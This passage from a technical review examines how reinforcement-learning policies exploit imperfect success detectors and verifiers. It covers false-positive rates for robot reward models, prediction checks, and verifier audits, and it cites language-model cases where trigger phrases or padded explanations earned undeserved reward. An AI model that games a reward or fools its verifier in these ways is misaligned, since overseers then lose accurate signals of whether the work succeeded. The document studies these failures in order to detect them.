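| True success rate | 23% (18–28) | 46% (39–53) | Yes |
| False-positive rate | 6% (4–10) | 33% (26–41) | Yes |

The interval for the false-positive rate is easiest to calculate from the odds, f/(1 − f), which equal Aa / (R(1 − b)). If the team labelled m accepted and n rejected episodes, the variance of the logarithm of the odds is approximately

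(1 − a)/(am) + b/((1 − b)n) + 1/A + 1/R.

At the later checkpoint the odds are 180/360, or 0.5, and the variance of the log odds is about 0.030. The standard error is therefore 0.17, which gives a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.70 for the odds and 26% to 41% for the false-positive rate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the sample of accepted episodes. Doubling that sample to 200 would narrow the interval for the false-positive rate to 28–39%, while doubling the rejected sample would barely change it.

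A team that can collect few labels could therefore label only accepted episodes and track the first two rows of the table. It could also put a lower limit on the false-positive rate. Even if all 400 rejected episodes were failures, the rate would be 180 out of 580, or 31%. The team couldn't set a useful upper limit without labeling rejected episodes, because the rate would be close to 100% if nearly all the rejected episodes were successes.

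### Reading the change

The false-positive rate clearly rises in this example, but the rise does not mean that the policy has found a new way to fool the detector. Under ideal training on a yes-or-no reward, going from 25% to 60% acceptance would by itself raise the false-positive rate from 6% to 24% and leave the share of acceptances that are false at 20%. The measured share is 30%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +22 percentage points, so this increase could be chance. We can conclude from the labels that accepted failures became much more common, but not that they grew faster than accepted successes.

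The false share has to be measured separately for each task, because the share pooled across tasks can rise even when it stays the same on every task. Li and colleagues calculated that this effect alone would raise the pooled share across their 64 problems by 5.7 percentage points.

Wan and colleagues propose another measure, the fraction of the reward gain that is real. They divide the gain measured by a panel of independent verifiers by the gain measured by the training detector. In the example, with human labels in place of the panel, the ratio is 23 points divided by 35, or about 0.66, so roughly a third of the apparent improvement is false. They advise reporting both gains along with the ratio, which becomes unstable when the detector's gain is small.

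### Separate rates for each kind of failure

A single false-positive rate can hide a kind of failure that the detector almost always accepts. Suppose the task is to open the middle drawer. Of the 30 labelled false positives, 24 opened the wrong drawer and 6 failed in other ways. Of the 45 failures in the rejected sample, 3 opened the wrong drawer and 42 failed in other ways. Scaling up the counts for each kind of failure separately gives the following.

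| | Accepted | Rejected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the wrong drawer | 144 | 24 | 86% (65–95) |
| Other failures | 36 | 336 | 10% (5–19) |
| All failures | 180 | 360 | 33% (26–41) |

The overall rate of 33% is far from both other rates. The interval for the wrong drawer is wide because it depends on only three labelled rejections, so labelling more rejected episodes would help narrow it.

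The team should define categories of failure before training, so that nobody can redraw them to fit the results. Labellers still need a category for unexpected failures, with a short written description of each. They should also note side effects in successful episodes. Luo and colleagues counted every episode in which the arm pulled out the wrong drawer, whether or not it also opened the right one. That share rose by 15.7 points after training with Robometer, while the share of wrong-object failures alone rose by 10.9 points.

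### What zero errors can show

Suppose a team labels 300 randomly chosen failures and finds that the detector rejected all of them. If the true false-positive rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result rules out rates much above 1%, but the rate could still be 0.5% or lower. When the detector has rejected every labeled failure, the upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of failures.

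A false positive rate of 1% can still affect what a policy learns. One run by Luo and colleagues on a drawer task had 5,040 episodes. If 80% of those failed and the detector accepted 1% of the failures, it would reward about 40 failed episodes. That may be enough to reinforce a mistake if the policy made the same one in all of them.

The limit is weaker if the evidence comes from accepted episodes. If none of the 100 labelled accepted episodes in the worked example had been a failure, 3% of all accepted episodes could still have been failures. With 600 accepted episodes and about 360 rejected failures, the false-positive rate could then have been nearly 5%.

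*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of verifiers for language models, warns that a measured rate of zero applies only to the cases tested. It also reports a rate as "N/A" when there are no cases to calculate it from. That can easily happen late in training, when failures become scarce. If a policy fails only 3% of the time, a team needs about 10,000 episodes to collect 300 failures. The share of all episodes that are failures the detector accepted is then more useful, because a team can still estimate it when the sample contains no failures.

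### The optimizer is part of the test

If false positives don't increase during a run, that shows only that this optimizer did not exploit the detector within its budget. A stronger optimizer might. In the drawer experiments, the selectors exploited Robometer far more than full fine-tuning did. The measured exploitation is therefore a lower bound on what is possible.

The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, can also change the result. Li and colleagues tried five learning rates with the Adam optimizer. When the verifier accepted a particular wrong answer on only one problem, that answer declined relative to the right one in all ten runs at each of the three smallest rates, and rose relative to it in all ten at each of the two largest. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, tripling the learning rate increased the average rise in the false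 share from 3 percentage points to 60. Testing only the smaller of those two rates would have made the verifier seem fairly safe.

A sensible test starts with the planned optimizer and budget, then repeats the run with larger steps, a weaker KL penalty or more training. If exploitation appears only in the harsher runs, the team learns how much margin it has. But a harsher run can also fail in ways the planned one would not. At one of the two largest learning rates, the model's accuracy on the right answers fell to 27.5%, which is too low for deployment.

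Wan and colleagues also recommend searching directly for inputs that the detector wrongly accepts. In their September 2026 survey, they wrote that no one in robotics had yet done this for a learned verifier. Such a search can prove that a weakness exists, but not that a policy will find it. For example, a robot can't exploit an altered image that fools the detector if it can't make the camera record that image.

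### A detector that worked once can fail a new policy

Testing a detector only with the policy that trained alongside it can be misleading. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, demonstrated this with rewards learned from comparisons. A policy supplied pairs of clips, and a simulated judge used the true reward to pick the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned from those choices while the policy trained on the reward model's output. The researchers then froze the reward model and used it to train new policies from scratch.

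McKinney and colleagues varied how much training the original policy got between rounds of comparisons in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and used each to train five new policies. More training between rounds produced better original policies but worse new ones. They suspect that a well-trained policy supplied mostly good clips, so the reward model learned too little about the poor behaviour that every new policy starts with.

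A related failure occurred in a small simulated world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The original policies rarely visited the other room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes gave it a high score. Some new policies went there and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models prevented this. The original policies performed about the same with one reward model or the average of five, so their performance did not reveal the problem.

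These were simple tasks, and the rewards were not success detectors. But a detector that keeps learning during training, like the one in *EvoHIL*, could have the same weakness. A team can test for this by freezing the final version and training a new policy against it.

A repaired detector also needs a new test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with hand-written rewards that policies were known to exploit. One, for an insulin treatment simulator, put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health. The method compares episodes from the exploiting policy with episodes from a reference policy, then learns a correction to the reward from simulated human preferences.

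Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then used the repaired rewards to train new policies with different random seeds. In simulations of motorway traffic, pandemic policy and insulin treatment, the new policies did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. When training continued for longer than it had during the repair, the traffic and pandemic policies held steady or improved, but the insulin policies eventually got worse. They advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. Similarly, testing a detector over a certain number of training steps gives little evidence of how it will hold up in longer runs.

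*Checking the Checkers* describes a similar limit with a language-model judge. Fine-tuning the judge on phrases that had fooled it cut the average number of false positives during policy training from 655 to 42, and no policy collapsed by exploiting it. But a new search found other phrases that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### Cost, noise and the training recipe

The most obvious objection to closed-loop measurement is the number of episodes and labels it needs. Suppose a team starts three runs against the detector and three control runs from each of two initial policies, and saves four checkpoints per run. Including the initial policies, the team must test 50 policies. At 1,000 episodes and 150 labels per policy, that requires 50,000 episodes and 7,500 labels.

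This is feasible in simulation. Luo and colleagues tested 41 policies on 512 episodes each in one of their studies, and a program labelled all 20,992. It isn't feasible on a real robot. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) presents 3,718 labelled real-robot episodes that last about 26 hours in total, or about 25 seconds each on average. At that length, 50,000 episodes would take about 350 hours of robot time, not counting scene resets, and the 7,500 labelled episodes would make about 52 hours of video.

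A smaller design would have one initial policy, three runs per reward, and labels only at the start and end. It would need 1,050 labels across seven policies, or about seven hours of video. A team can also label episodes that the robot performs during training anyway. Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, counted false positives this way while their robot learned to move a bowl. Labelling random samples from successive stretches of training would show roughly how false positives change over time. If an episode ends as soon as the detector accepts it, the labeller has to judge the scene at that moment, because nobody can know whether the robot would have succeeded later.

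The control run is the harder part on a real robot, because it needs ground truth for every training episode. Real-robot runs are often short enough for a person to label every episode, as in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. For longer runs, a team can train in simulation and test the final policies on hardware, as Luo and colleagues did.

| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A program labels every episode | People or a physical test label random samples |
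| Control runs | Cheap | Somebody or something must judge every training episode |
| Checkpoints | Many | Start and end, plus samples from training episodes |
| Main weakness | Errors on simulated images may differ from errors on real ones | Too few episodes to reveal rare failures |

Another objection is that the results are noisy. More episodes from the same run make the estimate for that policy more precise, but they don't show what the next run would do. Luo and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by resampling both training runs and test episodes.

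The number of runs also limits how strong the evidence can be. A permutation test measures how often shuffling the reward labels among the runs produces a gap at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per reward, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 10%, however large the gap is. The limit falls to about 3% with four runs per reward and 0.8% with five. Luo and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.8% in their main comparison.

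Labelling errors also add noise, and they could bias the comparison if labellers know which episodes come from a late checkpoint. Mixing the episodes from all checkpoints and both rewards, and hiding each episode's source from the labellers, makes the errors affect every condition about equally.

The measured false-positive rate depends on the training recipe as well as the detector, so a report should name the initial policy, the optimizer and the budget along with the rate. Comparisons between detectors may carry over to other recipes better than the rates themselves do. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the learning rate affected whether the false share rose or fell. But in 10 of 11 combinations of training method and learning rate, the false share ended higher when more problems accepted the same wrong answer. In the other combination, training broke down. This was only a toy task,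 but it suggests that a team choosing between two detectors should test both with the same recipe, then check whether the order is the same under a second one.

### What researchers have measured so far

*Checking the Checkers* ends by recommending that studies of imperfect verifiers report both error rates, or Youden's index, with an interval, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Researchers should also test false positives and false negatives separately, and try to fool any verifier that is itself a model. For the training run, the paper recommends reporting the true reward alongside the training reward, giving results at both the final and the best checkpoint, and using several random seeds. It also recommends testing more than one family of models, adding comparison runs with random rewards and format-only rewards, and breaking results down by problem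 and category.

Most of this also applies to robots. Wan and colleagues give a similar list that adds the number of labels used to calculate each error rate, the agreement between two annotators, and whether the episodes came from a person, a script or the policy under test.

*Checking the Checkers* also says that tests on fixed outputs may understate how often a policy produces exploitable false positives, and that nobody had measured this directly in reinforcement learning. Taken literally, the second claim is too strong, since the survey itself cites the counts of 655 and 42 false positives during training. Mahmoud and colleagues had already tracked wrongly credited criteria every 25 steps, and Zhang had tracked the share of rewarded programs that were false positives over a whole run. Egashira and colleagues had also measured false-positive rates throughout training, though for errors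 they had planted themselves. *ContextRL* (2026) reports about 20,600 false positives among 230,000 answers in one pass through the training data, counting answers that were correct but reached by faulty reasoning. It gives only a single total, and another model labelled the answers. Since the survey appeared, Li and colleagues have calculated false positives exactly at every step, but again with planted errors, and with a very small model.

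The remark still holds for a stricter comparison, in which researchers measure an unmodified verifier's false-positive rate on fixed outputs, train a policy against that verifier, and measure the rate the same way during training. The existing studies each cover part of this comparison, but they use different measures before and during training, or rely on another model for the labels.

The gap is larger for robots. Liang and colleagues reported only total counts for their bowl experiment. Luo and colleagues reported how often each kind of failure occurred and how it scored, but not the detector's false-positive rate at each checkpoint. None of these robot studies includes a curve of the false-positive rate for a policy that trained on real camera images.

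## Can exploitation be predicted before training?

Closed-loop measurement detects exploitation only after a team has completed several training runs. The first-order rule suggests a test that needs only the initial policy, because the rule compares a failure's score with the scores of the policy's other episodes, and a team can measure both before training starts. Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check and tried it on their drawer and stacking tasks.

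### Scoring the initial policy's own failures

The check has four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on a fixed set of evaluation episodes.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the reward model the team plans to use.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they compete with.

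A flag means that training is likely to make the failure more common. In the main drawer experiment, the check flags Robometer because its average score was 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all episodes, even though successes averaged slightly higher, at 0.64.

The check used between 120 and 512 episodes per study, while a single training run used 5,040. A program can label the episodes in simulation, and on a real robot a person can label that one set by watching the videos. Luo and colleagues used Robometer to score the initial policy's 120 hardware trials, and its scores averaged 0.59 on wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall. The check would therefore flag Robometer on real camera images too. But only 10 of those trials were wrong-object failures, and they did not train a policy on real images to test the prediction.

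### Which episodes a failure competes with

The fourth step depends on what the policy would otherwise have done. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other episode, including the many in which the arm achieves almost nothing, so the right comparison is with the mean over all episodes.

In the stacking task with a near-red decoy, the initial policy chose which cube to put on the block mainly by position. In one of the two scenes, about three quarters of its stacks used the cube in the first position, and that share hardly changed when the researchers swapped the two cubes. When the policy stacks the decoy, it therefore does so instead of stacking the target, so the check compares wrong stacks with correct ones.

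Robometer's scores depended on position too. Stacks from the second position scored higher, whichever cube the robot had used.

| Cube on the block | Taken from first position | Taken from second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

When the target cube was in the first position and the decoy was in the second, wrong stacks scored 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would make wrong stacks more common, and they rose from 20% to 69%. After the cubes were swapped, wrong stacks scored 0.52 and correct ones 0.73, and training eliminated the wrong stacks.

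In a third, harder test, the target stayed in the first position, but the decoy was near-red in half of the training episodes and blue in the other half. Robometer gave stacks of the blue decoy very low scores. Applied to each decoy colour separately, the rule predicted that the target's share of stacks would fall with the near-red decoy. But the policy makes a single choice of position for both colours, so Luo and colleagues pooled the colours and predicted that the share would rise for both. It rose by 52 percentage points with the near-red decoy and 47 with the blue one. Mixing in episodes with a blue decoy eliminated wrong stacks, which had reached 69% without those episodes.

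The prediction depends on which behaviours are compared. Comparing wrong stacks with all episodes would have raised a false alarm in both arrangements where wrong stacks disappeared. Comparing wrong-object failures with successes would have missed the growth of those failures in the main drawer experiment, because their 0.61 was below the successes' 0.64. Predicting exploitation therefore requires working out which behaviours the policy trades against each other, which in the stacking task meant running episodes with the cubes swapped.

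### Nine studies

The next table lists all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues applied the check to full fine-tuning. The comparison mean covers all episodes for the drawer task but only correct stacks for the stacking task.

| Task and reward | Wrong-object mean | Comparison mean | Prediction | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Growth (made afterwards) | 14% → 25% |
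| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Growth | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, bowl experiment's reward | 0.70 | 0.63 | Growth | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second initial policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Growth (made afterwards) | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No growth | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Growth | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No growth | 18% → 0% |
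| Stacking, target first, both decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | No growth | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No growth | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions agreed with the results, and the researchers made seven of them before training. The rate rose slightly in only one "no growth" study, and by no more than in the control runs. Guessing would get all seven advance predictions right only once in 128 times. However, the studies overlap a great deal, since eight of the nine used Robometer or a reward built from it, and all nine came from two tasks and one team.

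The check predicts the direction of the change but not its size. Robometer's gap between the two means was 0.29 for the first drawer policy and 0.36 for the second. Yet for the first policy, wrong-object failures rose 9.2 points more than in the control runs, and for the second, only 5.3 points more.

To estimate the increase in wrong-object failures, Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial episodes by exp(r/β), as in the formula for ideal training. They chose β so that the mean reward rose as much as it had in the real runs. The estimated increases were 7.2 points for the first policy and 3.9 for the second, compared with measured increases of 10.2 and 3.8. But choosing β this way requires knowing how far the reward rises, which nobody knows until training is over. The estimate can also be far off. With the small classifier trained on the robot's own failures, it gave a 33-point rise in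 success, when the actual rise was 16 points.

### Taking away the credit for moving the wrong object

A correct prediction doesn't prove the explanation behind it. If wrong-object failures spread because Robometer rewards the movement of the wrong object, they should stop spreading once that part of the reward is gone. To test this, Luo and colleagues changed the images Robometer scored. After each simulated episode, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position and rendered the eight frames again. If the arm had pulled out only the upper drawer, the new frames showed the arm in front of a cabinet where nothing had moved.

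On the drawer task, the mean score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean score of successes hardly changed. Policies trained on this re-rendered reward raised their success rate by 14.1 points, and their wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 points, about the same as in the control runs. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained on the re-rendered reward failed by opening the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on Robometer's usual scores.

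Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them back. A simpler rule gave no reward to any episode in which an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. It cut successes from 88 to 25 in 512 episodes, because the policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of the original 88 successes.

These results are good evidence for the explanation, but the repair has limited use. It needs a simulator that can restore saved scenes, and it removes only the credit for moving unnamed objects. It would not correct errors involving a half-inserted peg or a gripper that hides the drawer it was supposed to open.

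### Auditing a verifier without a policy

Researchers can also test a verifier without running any policy. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain why a set of access-control rules had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, which gives 124,416 possible requests. A program can check them all and list exactly which features determine each decision. An explanation's true score rises when it cites those features and falls when it cites irrelevant ones.

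The researchers built seven kinds of flawed verifier and audited them on texts written for 60 requests. Some texts cited the right features, while others cited half of the right features, all ten features, or none. The audit measured each verifier's selection error and average error. Selection error is the probability that the verifier scores the worse of two texts higher, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Average error shows whether the verifier scores texts too high or too low on average.

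They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps. The model's true score was 0.73 before training and averaged 0.87 after training with the exact program as the reward.

| Flaw in the verifier | Selection error | Average error | Result | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.45 | +0.16 | Learning stalled | 0.71 |
| Accepts any set of features that settles the decision, however padded | 0.21 | +0.19 | Padding | 0.64–0.67 |
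| Checks for missing features but not irrelevant ones | 0.19 | +0.05 | Padding | 0.69 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.19 | −0.06 | Lower score, no padding | 0.65–0.68 |
| Relies on a language model to read the explanation | 0.09 | −0.07 | No clear harm | 0.87 |
| Uses an outdated policy | 0.07 | −0.08 | No clear harm | 0.84–0.88 |
| Can't tell some features apart | 0.04 | +0.02 | Little harm | 0.81–0.84 |

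Padding means citing irrelevant features along with the ones that matter. In one case, the model cited eight features when only three mattered. The verifier gave the explanation a perfect score, but its true score was 0.55.

The audit was most useful for the language-model judge. At the start of training, this judge gave explanations an average score of 0.88 when they deserved 0.73, so the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. But in the audit, the judge seldom preferred the worse text and scored slightly too low on average. The policy trained with it did about as well as those trained with the exact program.

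The two audit numbers were not enough to predict the stall. The verifier that checked only the decision also scored texts too high, but the policy had little to exploit because nearly every answer already received full reward. As a result, the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. To predict that, a team needs a short pilot run that measures how often all the answers in a group get the same reward.

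The size of the loss in true score did not replicate. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the test of the second verifier in the table ten times with different software, models and settings. The policy padded its explanations every time, but its true score fell by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs. A formula fitted to the original runs predicted a loss of 0.31 for one repeat, but the actual loss was 0.08. One weak model lost almost nothing at first, but lost 0.09 when the researchers gave it more supervised training before the test. A policy may therefore need some competence before it can exploit a verifier's errors.

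The audit detected the reward for padding because the researchers had included padded texts. A verifier would have passed the audit if none of the texts tested its weakness.

### Searching for behaviour that scores well

Another approach is to search for high-scoring behaviour and ask a person about it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, did this with a method called ReQueST. It uses a model of the environment to invent episodes, asks a user to label them, and retrains the reward model on the answers. One kind of invented episode is meant to expose false positives. It maximises

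r(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where r(τ) is the predicted reward for episode τ, p(τ) is how plausible the environment model finds it, and λ sets the weight on plausibility.

The episode that maximises this objective also maximises p(τ) × exp(r(τ)/λ), which closely resembles the formula for ideal training. If p were the initial policy's distribution over episodes, the search would return the episode that ideal training with β = λ makes most likely. But in ReQueST, p describes how the environment responds to actions, regardless of how they are chosen, so the search can also find behaviour that the initial policy would never produce.

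In a simple navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. The demonstrations ended at the goal, up and to the right of the start, and the reward model wrongly extrapolated high reward to positions further in that direction. The first high-scoring queries were in the far corner, beyond the goal. After the user labelled them as neutral, the reward model stopped giving the corner high reward. The final agent never entered the trap, while agents whose reward models were trained only on real episodes failed 75% of the time.

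The evidence for high-scoring queries in particular is weaker than that result suggests. ReQueST also uses queries about episodes that are uncertain, novel or low-scoring, and leaving out only the high-scoring queries did not hurt performance on the navigation task. The user was a program that always answered correctly. The navigation queries were single positions on a map, and the researchers wrote the model of the environment by hand. In a car-racing game with images, Reddy and colleagues had to restrict the search to episodes that were plausible under a learned model, because otherwise the queries were incomprehensible. A robot team would need a video model good enough for a person to tell whether a drawer in the generated video is open.

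### Tuning the instruction on demonstrations

The rewritten prompts in Demo2Reward (Gumbsch and colleagues) also rely on a measurement made before training. On the nut-assembly task, the reward rose during training but the arm never succeeded. Before training, the judge had accepted 5.3% of the unfinished clips from three demonstrations and only 0.6% of the finished ones. Youden's index was therefore slightly negative, and the theory of random errors predicts that a policy gets worse in that case.

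The index was a poor guide on another simulated task, fitting a square nut. Rewriting the instruction cut the judge's false positive rate from 1.4% to zero, but it also cut the share of successes that the judge accepted from 33% to 7%. Youden's index fell from 0.32 to 0.07, yet policies trained with the rewritten instruction did better. The percentages are rough because the clips come from few demonstrations, but the result suggests that a few false positives can matter more than many missed successes, at least when the policy can also learn from demonstrations, as it could here.

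The search for a better instruction can also produce one that includes details with little connection to the task. One instruction for pushing a mug under a coffee machine required a green dot near the spout. Another, for closing a box, required the box to be off the table, which was not part of the task. Policies trained with different rewritten instructions reached similar success rates, so these details did little harm in the simulated scenes. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction could overfit to its few demonstrations and stop working if the visual conditions change.

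### What the initial episodes cannot show

Luo and colleagues' check works only for failures that somebody has thought to label. They knew to look for wrong-object failures because they had put a distractor in the scene. A team with a new task could sort the initial policy's failures by score and watch the highest-scoring ones first. This would help it find and name kinds of failure it had not expected, if they occurred in the sample.

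Like a benchmark, the sample can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 episodes has a 60% chance of not appearing in a sample of 512, and behaviour that first appears during training can't be in the sample.

A team that plans to optimise strongly can't rely on a check of mean scores, because the highest scores then matter more than the average. The main drawer experiment had 72 wrong-object failures to score. If one in a hundred such failures earned a near-perfect score, there would be a 49% chance that none of the 72 did. Reweighting the episodes for a smaller β doesn't solve this. At β = 0.05, an episode that scores 1.0 counts 55 times as much as one that scores 0.8, so the estimate may depend on two or three episodes.

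### Why initial error rates predict so little

Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier's initial error rates don't predict whether training will slow down, stall or collapse, and that training can collapse even when the false-positive rate starts very low. This is compatible with the nine correct predictions by Luo and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. A rare but exploitable failure barely changes the overall false-positive rate. Luo and colleagues compared the score of one kind of failure with the scores of the episodes it could replace, and that comparison doesn't depend on how rare the failure is, provided that it appears in the sample.

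In the keyword experiments, when the checker accepted any answer containing "python", a wrong answer with that word earned a reward of 1, while Qwen's average reward at the start was a little above 0.2. The check would have flagged this error no matter how rarely the model used the word.

It would also have flagged "Certainly", which led to a plateau, and "let me verify", which faded. A flag therefore means that a failure has an initial advantage, but it doesn't show how far the failure will spread or whether true success will fall.

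Arunkumar and colleagues present their audit as a positive answer to Egashira and colleagues' negative finding. Their results support this for predicting the kind of damage, but not for predicting its size. Selection error is also an average over the texts the auditors wrote, so a rare trigger phrase would barely change it.

Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage partly resolves what a flag leaves open, and it can be calculated from the labels already collected in the check's second step. A team could therefore use one set of initial episodes to check both whether a failure outscores its competitors and whether the behaviour that earns the reward usually goes with success. Neither group tried the two measures together.
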